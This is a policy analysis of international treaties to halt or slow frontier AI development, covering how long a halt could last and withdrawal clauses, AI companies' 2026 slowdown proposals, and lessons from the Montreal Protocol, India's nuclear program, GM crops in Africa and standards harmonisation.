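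The country that is behind, with a 20% chance of winning, gets only 0.27 from racing, so it should be eager to join. The prediction that weaker countries would stay out and catch up could still hold, because the model assumes that if one country refuses, both race. A free-rider hopes that the others will hold back anyway, and if it expected them to do so for long enough, its chance of winning might rise above 74%. The parties could discourage free-riding by making clear that they would respond by resuming development or cutting off the country's chip supply.

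The model also assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a global catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since governments would presumably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. They also admit that correcting the assumption could make racing more attractive. Because the model has only two players, it cannot represent a small country that would never win a race but might suffer from one.

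### How long a halt would last

In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States halted frontier AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted without making other countries comply, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The first estimate still looks about right. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a measurement that puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The second estimate is harder to check because it depends on which country would be third and whether it could still buy chips. Finke assumes that the remaining outsiders would be much less able to build frontier AI than the United States or China, though still capable enough to matter, and gives no figure for the gap.

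A seven-month gap could also take China more or less than seven months to close. Followers learn from leaders' published research and can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). If the leader halted, followers would have less to copy and might slow down. But engineers and investors might move to the countries where development continued. Comparisons of public models also miss whatever developers have not released.

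An outsider that kept going after reaching the level at which the leader stopped would take the lead, and the parties to the treaty would then have to decide whether to resume development.

Finke looks at how they might do so, assuming that China and the members of NATO have signed a treaty limiting the computing power used in training. Finke recommends setting up an organisation at the start which, after a fixed period, would specify when the parties could safely relax the limits. Parties could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, such as if an outsider got enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and started building a data centre for them.

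For such cases, Finke suggests four months' notice of withdrawal. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the parties need to be free of the treaty's limits before the outsider can overtake them. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and a departing country would also have to give up its chips, so leaving would not help a party respond to a fast-moving outsider. Scher and colleagues expect chip denial and protective actions to deal with the outsider, while Finke assumes that the parties cannot reliably predict or prevent its growth in computing power.

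Even without an exit clause, a party might try to leave by citing a "fundamental change of circumstances" under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of building better AI than the parties could be such a change. But Article 62 applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and they would have trouble claiming they did not foresee this one after so much public argument about outsiders catching up.

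An outsider might gain only a brief advantage from free-riding. If it caught up and the parties resumed frontier development, it would again face rivals with more chips and money. It would also have helped end whatever safety the treaty had provided.

### The companies' proposals

In 2026, the companies that would have to obey such limits began asking for them. In June, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when necessary (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). Anthropic had just said that any credible slowdown would have to include leading developers in several countries, each able to check that the others had stopped. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across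 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

OpenAI gave more detail on 9 September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote for the company that governments should set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", and that safety should come first if developers cannot meet those bars without slowing the growth of capabilities. He called for compatible international standards and for mandatory American rules based on what models can do. The rules would apply only to the few well-funded companies at the frontier, and he did not want them to be used to restrict models with published weights.

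By then, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, though "[p]rogress will still seem fast". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he wants democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly agreed with Amodei. In November, he published a second part of the essay, proposing principles for legislation.

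These proposals are much looser than the MIRI draft. They set no numerical limit like 10²⁴ FLOP, and they call for a slower pace, not a halt that might last decades. A limit based on capabilities would also not constrain most outsiders, because very few have a company anywhere near it. Lehane expects models from around the world to get closer to today's frontier, but he did not explain what should happen to a country that rejects the shared standards.

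Anthropic was more explicit about China. On the day of Amodei's essay, its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China", according to Berkowitz. Combined with a slowdown at home, blocking these sales would roughly follow the logic of Nordhaus's club by keeping a rival from using the slowdown to catch up. It could also make China less willing to join a treaty.

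Critics doubt the companies' motives. Berkowitz quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Karpf also asks whether the industry should regulate itself.

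The suspicion is reasonable if the limits apply to everyone, because slowing all developers could keep the leading company in front. If the limits apply only to some countries, the leader has the most to lose. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want outsiders included or cut off from chips. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but outsiders have good reason to want someone else to set the limits.

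Agreement among executives has also not removed the incentive to keep developing frontier AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected than if both did. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles.

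### Speed against safety

Whether a treaty leaves outsiders worse off depends on how much AI progress they lose and how much safer they become. The added safety matters to them because a global catastrophe would harm them too.

Suppose an outsider loses 0.5% of everything it values in each year of a halt, through slower growth, later medical treatments and companies that never start. It would lose 10% over 20 years. Suppose it also counts a global catastrophe as losing everything. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. If the treaty removed that risk completely, the outsider would gain on balance from any halt shorter than 20 years. If the treaty only halved the risk, the halt would have to be shorter than ten years.

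For someone who thinks the risk is 0.1%, removing all of it would justify less than three months of delay. Kratsios calls such risks speculative, and on that view a halt lasting decades would do a poor country far more harm than good. The 0.5% is a made-up figure, and a higher one would shorten all these periods. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to many deaths in countries that had no part in deciding on it.

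The experts' figures are judgements that no one can check against past cases. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Using 5% instead of 10% halves the break-even times, but 5% is still far above the level at which a short pause would stop being worthwhile.

How well the treaty works matters as much as the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China could bring in nearly all other countries, or hold back those that refuse. If they are wrong, and the most careful developers stop while a careless one carries on, the treaty could make a catastrophe more likely. Outsiders would then be less safe as well as slower to develop AI. The calculation also omits the danger of protective actions, such as a strike on a data centre, which could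 start a war.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they argue that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. A government that shares their view of the risk could reasonably accept these drawbacks even if it had no say in the treaty. A government that does not share it would see a group of powerful countries withholding chips, and perhaps threatening force, to prevent something it does not believe will happen.

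The harm to most outsiders would also depend on how strictly the parties denied them ordinary computing power. A country that wants to run existing models in its clinics and schools adds little to the danger that Scher and colleagues describe. If the parties let it rent monitored chips, as the MIRI draft allows, it would lose much less and the treaty would remain about as safe. If they also cut off rented chips and online models, the country would lose AI it already uses, and the rest of the world would gain hardly any safety.

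## What happened to countries outside earlier restrictive treaties?

Some countries outside earlier restrictive treaties soon joined and lost little, while India stayed outside one for decades and was worse off as a result. The table compares three cases. The third fits poorly because most African states are parties to the treaty. Three hand-picked cases can show which outcomes are possible, but not how common they are.

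| | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Nuclear supply to India | Genetically modified (GM) crops in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| What countries stood to lose | Trade in the chemicals and in some goods containing them | Foreign reactors, uranium and know-how | Some sales to Europe |
| What it cost them | Little for most, since they joined early | Slower growth and, later, a fuel shortage | Disputed, possibly a lot for some crops |
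| Whether they joined | Nearly all did | No | Most were parties anyway |
| What they built | Chemical factories, then replacements | Their own reactors | Mostly conventional crops, with GM crops in a few countries |

### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs in September 1987. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) reports that scientists did not attribute the ozone "hole" over Antarctica to CFCs until March 1988. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) therefore calls ozone depletion "a truly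 precautionary issue".

Rich countries first promised to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1998, and later agreed to end almost all of it by the end of 1995. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year got ten more years to comply.

The treaty also restricted trade with outsiders. Its current rules are in UNEP's *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme:

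- From January 1990, parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs and of halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from outsiders.
- From January 1993, they had to ban exports of those chemicals to outsiders.
- They also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and stop importing them from outsiders. The list took effect in May 1992 and included refrigerators, air conditioners and fire extinguishers. Parties then had a year to act.

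The parties also considered banning goods, such as electronics, that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any. In 1993 their technical experts advised against it because traces of the chemicals would be expensive or impossible to detect, and the parties dropped the idea.

Article 4 lets parties exempt a non-member country from the bans if it meets the treaty's limits and submits data to prove it. The bans therefore penalise countries for failing to control the chemicals rather than simply for not joining.

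A developing country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol would lose its foreign suppliers of CFCs in 1993, when the treaty's ban on exports to non-parties took effect. By joining, it could get CFCs more easily and go on using them until 2010.

### Korea, China and India decide

South Korea offers the best evidence that the threat of trade restrictions mattered. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that Korean factories made 36% of the controlled chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and that Korea could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put the cost of adapting well above any aid it could expect. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to its main markets, the United States and Europe. Korea joined in 1992. A year later, the parties decided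 not to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, so the threat that most worried Korea's electronics industry worked without being carried out.

China and India refused to sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They used few ozone-depleting chemicals at the time, but they had more than a third of the world's people and fast-growing demand for refrigerators. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010). If both had kept expanding production, they could have undone much of what the treaty's parties achieved.

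Chinese ministries disagreed about joining the Montreal Protocol. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, interviewed officials and found that the State Planning Commission feared the treaty would hold back the economy. The chemical ministry worried about new factories closing and about depending on imported replacements for CFCs. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because members would not buy refrigerators made with CFCs from nonmembers. The ministries eventually agreed that China should join only if the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help.

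The OECD reports that China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, although firms that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. The treaty's ban on refrigerators from countries outside it had not yet begun, so it cannot have caused the fall directly. Foreign buyers may already have been moving away from CFCs, in which case joining the treaty would not by itself have brought them back.

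India had fewer reasons to join. About two-thirds of its users were small or informal businesses that the government had little idea how to find. Officials thought rich countries had caused the problem and should solve it, and they feared having to buy replacements that India could not make. Some Indians called the pressure to join "green imperialism".

In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. It began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover China and India if they joined. China ratified in June 1991. India became a party on 19 June 1992, according to the Indian environment ministry's *Montreal Protocol & Ozone Cell*.

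The developing countries had asked for technology transfers on "preferential and non-commercial terms", but the rich countries promised only "fair and most favourable conditions". In August 1990, India's environment minister told the upper house of parliament that parties would take "every practicable step" to make ozone-safe technology available (Rajya Sabha, 1990).

Developing countries have continued to receive funding. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports a total of $4.5 billion by June 2026, and UNEP puts India's share at about $345 million.

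Joining the Montreal Protocol did not slow these industries at first. China's use of CFCs and halons nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, and India's nearly tripled, as the treaty's grace period allowed. China then met the 1999 freeze on CFCs. Pfluger concludes that the Multilateral Fund paid most of the cost of switching away from these chemicals, and that the switch had relatively little effect on China's growth and exports.

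### Trade threat or money?

The 1987 Montreal Protocol already included trade bans and a grace period, yet very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the 1990 London meeting. Membership rose quickly once the Multilateral Fund existed. China and India had both said openly that they would not join without money. Pfluger considers payments the main reason they ratified, and Zhao and Ortolano call the Fund the "dominant incentive" for China.

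But the parties also strengthened the threat of trade restrictions in London. The original treaty banned only developing countries from exporting the chemicals to outsiders, and the London amendment extended the ban to rich countries, the main producers. This mattered to China, which imported about 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991. Because both incentives grew at the same time, the order of events cannot show how much each contributed.

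Economists have tended to emphasize the treaty's trade measures. Dugoua cites Scott Barrett's view that these measures solved the treaty's enforcement problem. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, studied how one government's decision to ratify affected others. Dugoua reports that Wagner concluded trade measures helped make membership nearly universal.

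The OECD thinks nobody can measure the two effects separately, but it offers a plausible account of how they worked together. The Fund brought in China and India, whose home markets were large enough that they could do without foreign trade in CFCs. Once they had joined, the remaining outsiders had hardly anyone left to trade with. By 1997 only 24 countries remained outside, with about 120 million people in total and no major producer among them.

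Later evidence also suggests that trade affects participation. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) found in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* that countries with more regional trade agreements ratified amendments to the Protocol sooner, especially if the agreements mentioned ozone. These countries had already joined the original treaty, so the finding does little to explain why they joined it.

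Payments had a drawback. Some countries quickly built more capacity to make the chemicals so that they could claim more compensation for closing it.

### The replacements were not ready

DeSombre disputes the common explanation that the treaty succeeded because cheap replacements for CFCs already existed. DuPont, the largest American producer, had stopped looking for most replacements around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when international limits looked likely. Many of the new chemicals cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so companies were unlikely to develop them unless buyers had to switch.

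Dugoua tested this by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible replacements, and comparing the counts with those for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the replacements rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases, of 135% and 180%. Patenting rose gradually over several years, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions, since they would probably have filed a burst of patents as soon as governments signed.

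Some replacements were cheaper than CFCs. Texas Instruments redesigned its electronics manufacturing so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year. A restrictive treaty can therefore increase research in one direction while closing off another. Outsiders benefited too, because companies in rich countries did much of the research and the Fund later paid for many poorer countries to use the results.

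The grace period could also hurt the countries that used it, by leaving them with equipment that no longer sold abroad. In 1997, African governments asked for controls on imports of used refrigerators because they feared the refrigerators would keep them dependent on CFCs. Smuggling also grew, to an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year, partly because some countries could still legally make what others had banned.

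### India's reactors

India stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. Under the treaty, only countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, so India would have had to give up the right to build nuclear weapons to join. Indian governments called this discriminatory. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

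Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The main exporting countries began meeting in London the next year and published common export guidelines in 1978. Their organisation, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, is not based on a treaty, and each member applies the guidelines through its own export controls. The group included France, which did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. India therefore lost its suppliers partly because of a treaty it had rejected and partly because of an informal arrangement that extended beyond the treaty's members.

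A 1978 American law tightened the restrictions by making most nuclear exports conditional on international inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar condition in 1992. India refused to open its weapons facilities to inspectors, but it was never completely cut off. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for the two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, France took over, followed later by China and Russia.

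India responded by building reactors itself. Canadian engineers had helped design two heavy-water reactors in Rajasthan, and Indian engineers finished the second without them in 1981. They turned the design into a standard reactor of about 220 megawatts and later built larger versions. Heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, so India did not need foreign enrichment plants. It also developed its own fuel factories, heavy-water plants and suppliers of large components. By 2008 it had 17 power reactors, most of them Indian-built, with a combined capacity of 4,120 megawatts.

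India's nuclear industry was impressive but supplied little power. In the 1980s, Indian planners aimed for 10,000 megawatts by 2000, but they reached about 2,700. Sanctions were only part of the reason, and India might have missed the target without them. In *The Power of Promise* (2012), the physicist M. V. Ramana argues that much of the blame lies with the cost of nuclear power and how India's atomic energy department made decisions.

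The fuel shortage is easier to connect to the denial of supply. India's uranium mines could not keep up with its new reactors, and it could not buy enough uranium abroad. According to the state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation of India, its reactors ran at about 90% of capacity in 2002–03 but only 50% in 2008–09. At 90%, they would have produced roughly 14 billion more kilowatt-hours in 2008–09 (4,120 megawatts × 0.4 × 8,760 hours), about 2% of India's electricity. India's slow development of its own mines, partly due to local opposition, also contributed to the shortage.

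In 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a plan to restore civilian nuclear trade. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, accept inspections of the civilian ones and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver on 6 September 2008, although India still refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Uranium imports followed. Together with new domestic mines, they helped India's reactors reach about 80% of capacity by 2012–13.

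Plans to buy American and French reactors stalled in the decade after the waiver, partly over their price and partly because a 2010 Indian law could make suppliers liable for accidents. India had lost 34 years of normal nuclear trade, but it had kept its weapons and developed an industry that no longer depended much on foreign designs.

### Who kept GM crops out of Africa?

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which Europe cited in the WTO's biotech case, entered into force in September 2003. Under the Protocol, an importing country must have the chance to assess the risks of living GM organisms for planting before an exporter first ships them, and it may refuse them even if the science is uncertain. The Protocol does not ban GM crops, and it has no general trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's.

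The United States, Canada and Argentina stayed outside the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety while their farmers adopted genetically modified (GM) crops on a huge scale. They did lose some sales. American officials and farm groups estimated that Europe's halt to new GM approvals cost American maize growers about $300 million a year. But that halt began five years before the Protocol took effect, and the WTO panel that heard the three countries' complaints about the halt declined to apply the Protocol to them.

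Most African countries, by contrast, joined the Protocol. In *Starved for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues that Europe's caution kept GM crops away from African farmers who needed them. European governments paid for advice on regulation, campaign groups warned of dangers, and African exporters feared losing European customers. The UN Environment Programme also helped governments write the biosafety laws that the Protocol called for. Paarlberg thinks many of those laws copied a European system meant for rich, well-fed consumers.

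*Foregone Benefits of Important Food Crop Improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wesseler, Smart and colleagues, 2017) estimates that Nigeria would lose $33 million to $46 million and between 100 and 3,000 lives for each year's delay in approving an insect-resistant cowpea. The range for lives is wide because it is hard to predict who would grow the crop, who would eat it and how much their health would improve. The model estimates the losses from a delay whatever its cause, so it does not show that the Protocol caused one.

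Several countries' experience suggests that the Cartagena Protocol did not determine whether a country accepted GM crops. South Africa began growing them in the late 1990s, joined the Protocol in 2003 and kept growing them. Brazil also joined in 2003 and became the world's second-largest grower. Nigeria, another party, approved a GM cowpea in 2019. Zambia refused GM maize sent as food aid during a shortage in 2002, before the Protocol took effect and before Zambia joined it.

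Zambia's leaders cited concerns about both health and farm exports to Europe. EU rules on approving, tracing and labelling GM food applied to those exports whether or not Zambia was a party to the treaty. These rules are the clearest way European caution could affect African farmers, and they come from EU law rather than the treaty.

African governments may have overestimated how much growing GM crops would hurt their exports to Europe. In *Some Implications of GM Food Technology Policies for Sub-Saharan Africa*, Anderson and Jackson (2005) used a model of world trade to compare the gains from adopting the crops with the sales that African countries might lose in Europe. They found that Europe's import barriers would reduce the gains only slightly. If they were right, governments that rejected GM crops to protect exports made an expensive mistake. Still, fear of losing a market can affect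 policy even when the likely loss is small.

Domestic politics explains other decisions. Kenya passed a biosafety law in 2009, but its cabinet banned GM food imports in 2012 after a French study claimed that GM maize caused tumours in rats. The journal retracted the study the next year, yet Kenya kept the ban until 2022, when a new government lifted it during a drought. Opponents then challenged the decision in court.

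Some obstacles to GM crops in Africa would have remained even if European pressure had ended. Burkina Faso grew insect-resistant cotton from 2008 but gave it up around 2016 because the fibres were too short, which lowered the price its cotton companies could get. Many African farmers save their own seed, and seed companies expect little profit from crops such as cowpea and cassava, so companies had few suitable varieties to sell. Some consumers also did not want GM food.

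Paarlberg is probably right that European influence slowed the adoption of genetically modified crops in some countries. But most of the influence he describes came through aid, campaigning and market rules, and South Africa and Kenya made opposite choices about these crops even though both were parties to the Cartagena Protocol.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Concentrated supply is the closest parallel between India's nuclear program and AI. A few countries could deny India reactors and uranium, and a few could deny outsiders advanced AI chips. India's experience suggests that a large, determined country can build a domestic industry anyway, but that it will get less use from the technology for decades. AI changes much faster than reactor design did, so a country cut off from chips would be trying to catch up while the technology kept advancing. On the other hand, published AI models,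 unlike uranium, are easy to copy.

Substitutes help in some uses of AI, but probably not at the frontier. Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and did not care whether CFCs kept it cold. Similarly, a hospital that wants help reading scans may be satisfied with a small, specialised model that no treaty restricts. But if a treaty limits general capability because capability itself is dangerous, an equally capable substitute is no safer unless someone finds a way to control it.

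Export dependence would constrain outsiders as it did Korea only if the parties to an AI treaty could identify what they wanted to exclude. They could stop an outsider from selling access to an unapproved model. They would find it much harder to exclude a car or drug designed with one, for the same reason that the Montreal Protocol's parties gave up on restricting electronics cleaned with CFCs. A ban on AI services would also deprive the parties' own customers of those services. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy, and restrictions in an AI treaty would raise similar doubts.

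A treaty could offer countries money, computing power or access to approved models in return for joining. The Montreal Protocol's payments were affordable partly because CFCs were a small business; American companies sold a little over $500 million worth in 1987. Governments that expect AI to transform their economies would want far more for giving up the chance to develop frontier AI, and some might build data centres mainly to be paid for closing them. But most countries have no frontier developers to close, and cheap access to computing power might be enough to persuade them to join.

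A grace period would be riskier for AI than it was for CFCs. Developing countries could use CFCs for ten more years because their small emissions did limited harm in that time. If a single training run could cause a catastrophe, as supporters of the strictest proposals fear, no grace period for such runs would be safe. A grace period for paperwork or safety testing of ordinary AI products would be much easier to defend.

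The ozone and nuclear cases also differ in what outsiders hoped to gain. Countries did not expect CFCs to bring them military advantage or global leadership, so China and India could bargain over the price of stopping. India wanted to keep its nuclear weapons, and neither a fuel shortage nor decades of lost trade persuaded it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that regards frontier AI as essential to its security may behave more like India did over nuclear weapons than like Korea did over CFCs.

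## Do common standards lower costs and build trust?

Common standards usually save money for a company that sells AI in several countries, but they can raise costs for a company that sells in only one. Past agreements on standards also seem to have reduced exports from some poorer countries outside them. There is little evidence that common standards make people trust AI more, and hardly any that an international standard does this better than a national one.

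### Rules, tests and standards

Governments can reduce fragmentation by adopting one shared rule, which economists call harmonisation. If five countries require the same bias test for hiring software, a company can run the test once. The EU AI Act harmonises rules across the EU's 27 members. The Council of Europe's convention harmonises much less, because its parties can carry out its general duties in very different ways.

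Under full mutual recognition, countries keep their own rules, but a product that is legal in one member country is legal in all of them. Many governments recognise only each other's testing. A Canadian laboratory can then certify that a product meets European rules, so the exporter does not have to hire a European one. Article 39 of the AI Act allows this for assessors in countries that have an agreement with the EU.

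Mutual recognition is easiest between countries with similar rules, but AI rules are not very similar. According to IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, a White House order of June 2026 on frontier models relies on voluntary cooperation by developers, while California has had a binding law on frontier AI in force since January. China has the world's most extensive rules on AI-generated content, but a certificate that a model's videos are correctly labeled does not show a regulator whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

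Governments can also keep different laws but accept the same technical standard as evidence that a company complies. A technical standard is a detailed, agreed description of how to do something, and following it is usually voluntary. Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023. To meet it, an organisation has to assign responsibility, assess risks and effects on people, keep records and correct problems. An independent auditor can certify that it does so. But the certificate covers only the organisation's management, so a certified company can still release a faulty model.

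The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following that standard meets the requirements it covers. For some systems that identify people by their faces or bodies, following the standards also lets a company assess its own compliance instead of paying an outside assessor.

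ISO/IEC 42001 does not bring this legal benefit. Commission researchers Soler Garrido and colleagues (2024) explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that existing international standards tend to treat risk as a threat to an organisation's own objectives. The Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. CEN and CENELEC therefore drafted a separate quality-management standard and released it for comment in October 2025. A company that sells worldwide may end up following both standards.

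Critics of standards worry about fixing methods too early. Committees usually take years to agree on a standard, while researchers may find a flaw in a test for dangerous AI capabilities within months. If a law refers to that test, companies may have to keep running it after experts have stopped trusting it. ISO/IEC 42001 mostly avoids this problem by describing management instead of tests, but a buyer therefore learns little from it about any particular model. Waiting for better methods can also delay regulation. CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline, which was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

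### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

An international standard can affect a country's laws even if the country has joined no AI treaty. When a WTO member needs a technical regulation, meaning a compulsory rule about a product, Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires it to use the relevant international standard as a basis. This applies if the standard exists or is nearly finished, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for the member's legitimate aims. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows an international standard and pursues an aim such as safety is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily.

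Peru used Article 2.4 against the EU in a case that ended in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species found mainly in European waters. An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a word such as "Peruvian". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru, which had shown that the standard would be an effective and appropriate way to meet the EU's aim of not misleading shoppers.

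A country outside an AI treaty could use the article in the same way, to challenge the parties at the WTO if their product rules departed from an international standard. But it would also have to base its own product rules on the standard or be ready to defend its reasons for not doing so.

In the sardines case, the Appellate Body also accepted that an international standard could count even if the issuing body had not adopted it by consensus. A government could therefore have to justify departing from a standard it opposed or had no part in writing. Each national standards body has one vote at ISO, but drafting takes experts, travel and years of meetings, which many countries cannot afford. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work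 on AI governance. Only European bodies vote on CEN and CENELEC standards.

Article 2.4 does not oblige any country to regulate AI. It covers goods, so it could apply to a medical scanner or robot that contains AI. An online chatbot is probably a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has no equally strong duty. ISO/IEC 42001 might be irrelevant to a product rule, because it deals with how an organisation is run.

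### What five assessments cost

Suppose a company sells hiring software in five countries. Each country requires its own assessment, which costs 60,000 euros, so the company pays 300,000. The countries then agree on a shared assessment that costs 80,000 euros, and each adds a 10,000-euro local check, for example of compliance with its own discrimination law. The company now pays 130,000 euros.

But one of the five may insist that the shared rule be at least as strict as its own. Suppose this adds requirements for outside auditors and continuous monitoring, which raise the price of the shared assessment by 200,000 euros.

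| Arrangement | Calculation | Total in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assessments | 5 × 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Shared assessment with local checks | 80,000 + 5 × 10,000 | 130,000 |
| Stricter shared assessment with local checks | 280,000 + 5 × 10,000 | 330,000 |
| Full mutual recognition | 1 × 60,000 | 60,000 |

The original shared assessment saves the company 170,000 euros, so if its price rises by more than that, the company no longer saves money. The extra spending may still buy something worthwhile, such as software that wrongly rejects fewer qualified applicants.

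The result also depends on how many countries a company sells in. With the original shared assessment, a company that sells in two countries pays 100,000 euros instead of 120,000, but a company that sells in only one pays 90,000 instead of 60,000. With the stricter assessment, a company saves money only if it sells in at least six countries. A common rule can therefore help a multinational and hurt a local rival, even though both pay the same fee.

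The saving would be smaller if some of the countries had no rules before the treaty. If only three of the five had required an assessment, the company would have paid 180,000 euros, and the first shared assessment would have saved it 50,000. Guterres and the critics of treaties disagree partly about how many countries would have rules without a treaty.

### What happens to exporters left out?

Harmonised standards tend to increase trade. Schmidt and Steingress (2019), in *No double standards*, built a database of the national and international standards that different countries treat as equivalent. They compared trade in products before and after countries harmonised a standard, with unharmonised products as a control. Harmonisation raised trade in a product by an average of 0.67%, about as much as cutting a tariff by 2.1 percentage points. This effect is small, but harmonisation is so common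 that they estimate it adds 0.27% to world trade each year, more than twice the contribution of tariff cuts.

About three-quarters of the increase came from higher sales of products that companies were already exporting. Schmidt and Steingress explain this with a model in which a company must invest heavily before it can meet a standard, so only the more productive companies do. This fits the complaint that standards favour established companies, although in their model less productive companies also benefit a little from higher demand.

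An average for world trade does not show how common standards affect outsiders. *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008) found that regional agreements on standards increase trade among participants but not necessarily with other countries. Harmonisation may reduce outsiders' exports, especially to countries that had to raise their standards.

Chen and Mattoo distinguished two costs of meeting a new standard. A company pays a fixed cost to redesign its product, however many units it sells, and a variable cost for each unit, such as extra labour or materials. When several countries adopt one standard, an exporter has to redesign its product only once. This helps companies with high fixed costs most, and Chen and Mattoo expected these to be mainly in rich countries. If the new standard is also stricter, each unit becomes more expensive to make, and they expected this to hurt companies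 in developing countries most.

They tested this with trade among 42 countries, 14 of them developing, from 1986 to 2001. For each industry they recorded which EU directives and recognition agreements applied, and they controlled for changes in each exporting and importing industry. An earlier draft, *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004), gives these estimates for exports into the region from countries outside an agreement:

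| What the region's countries agreed | Exports from rich outsiders | Exports from developing outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| One more harmonised directive | up 34% | down 16% |
| Mutual recognition closed to outsiders' products | down 28% | down 39% |
| Mutual recognition open to outsiders' products | more than doubled | nearly tripled |

The 16% fall combines two results. Developing countries' exports fell by 22% to countries that had to raise their standards, but rose by 5% to Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, where standards were already strict. So the harm seems to come from the stricter requirements rather than from having a common standard.

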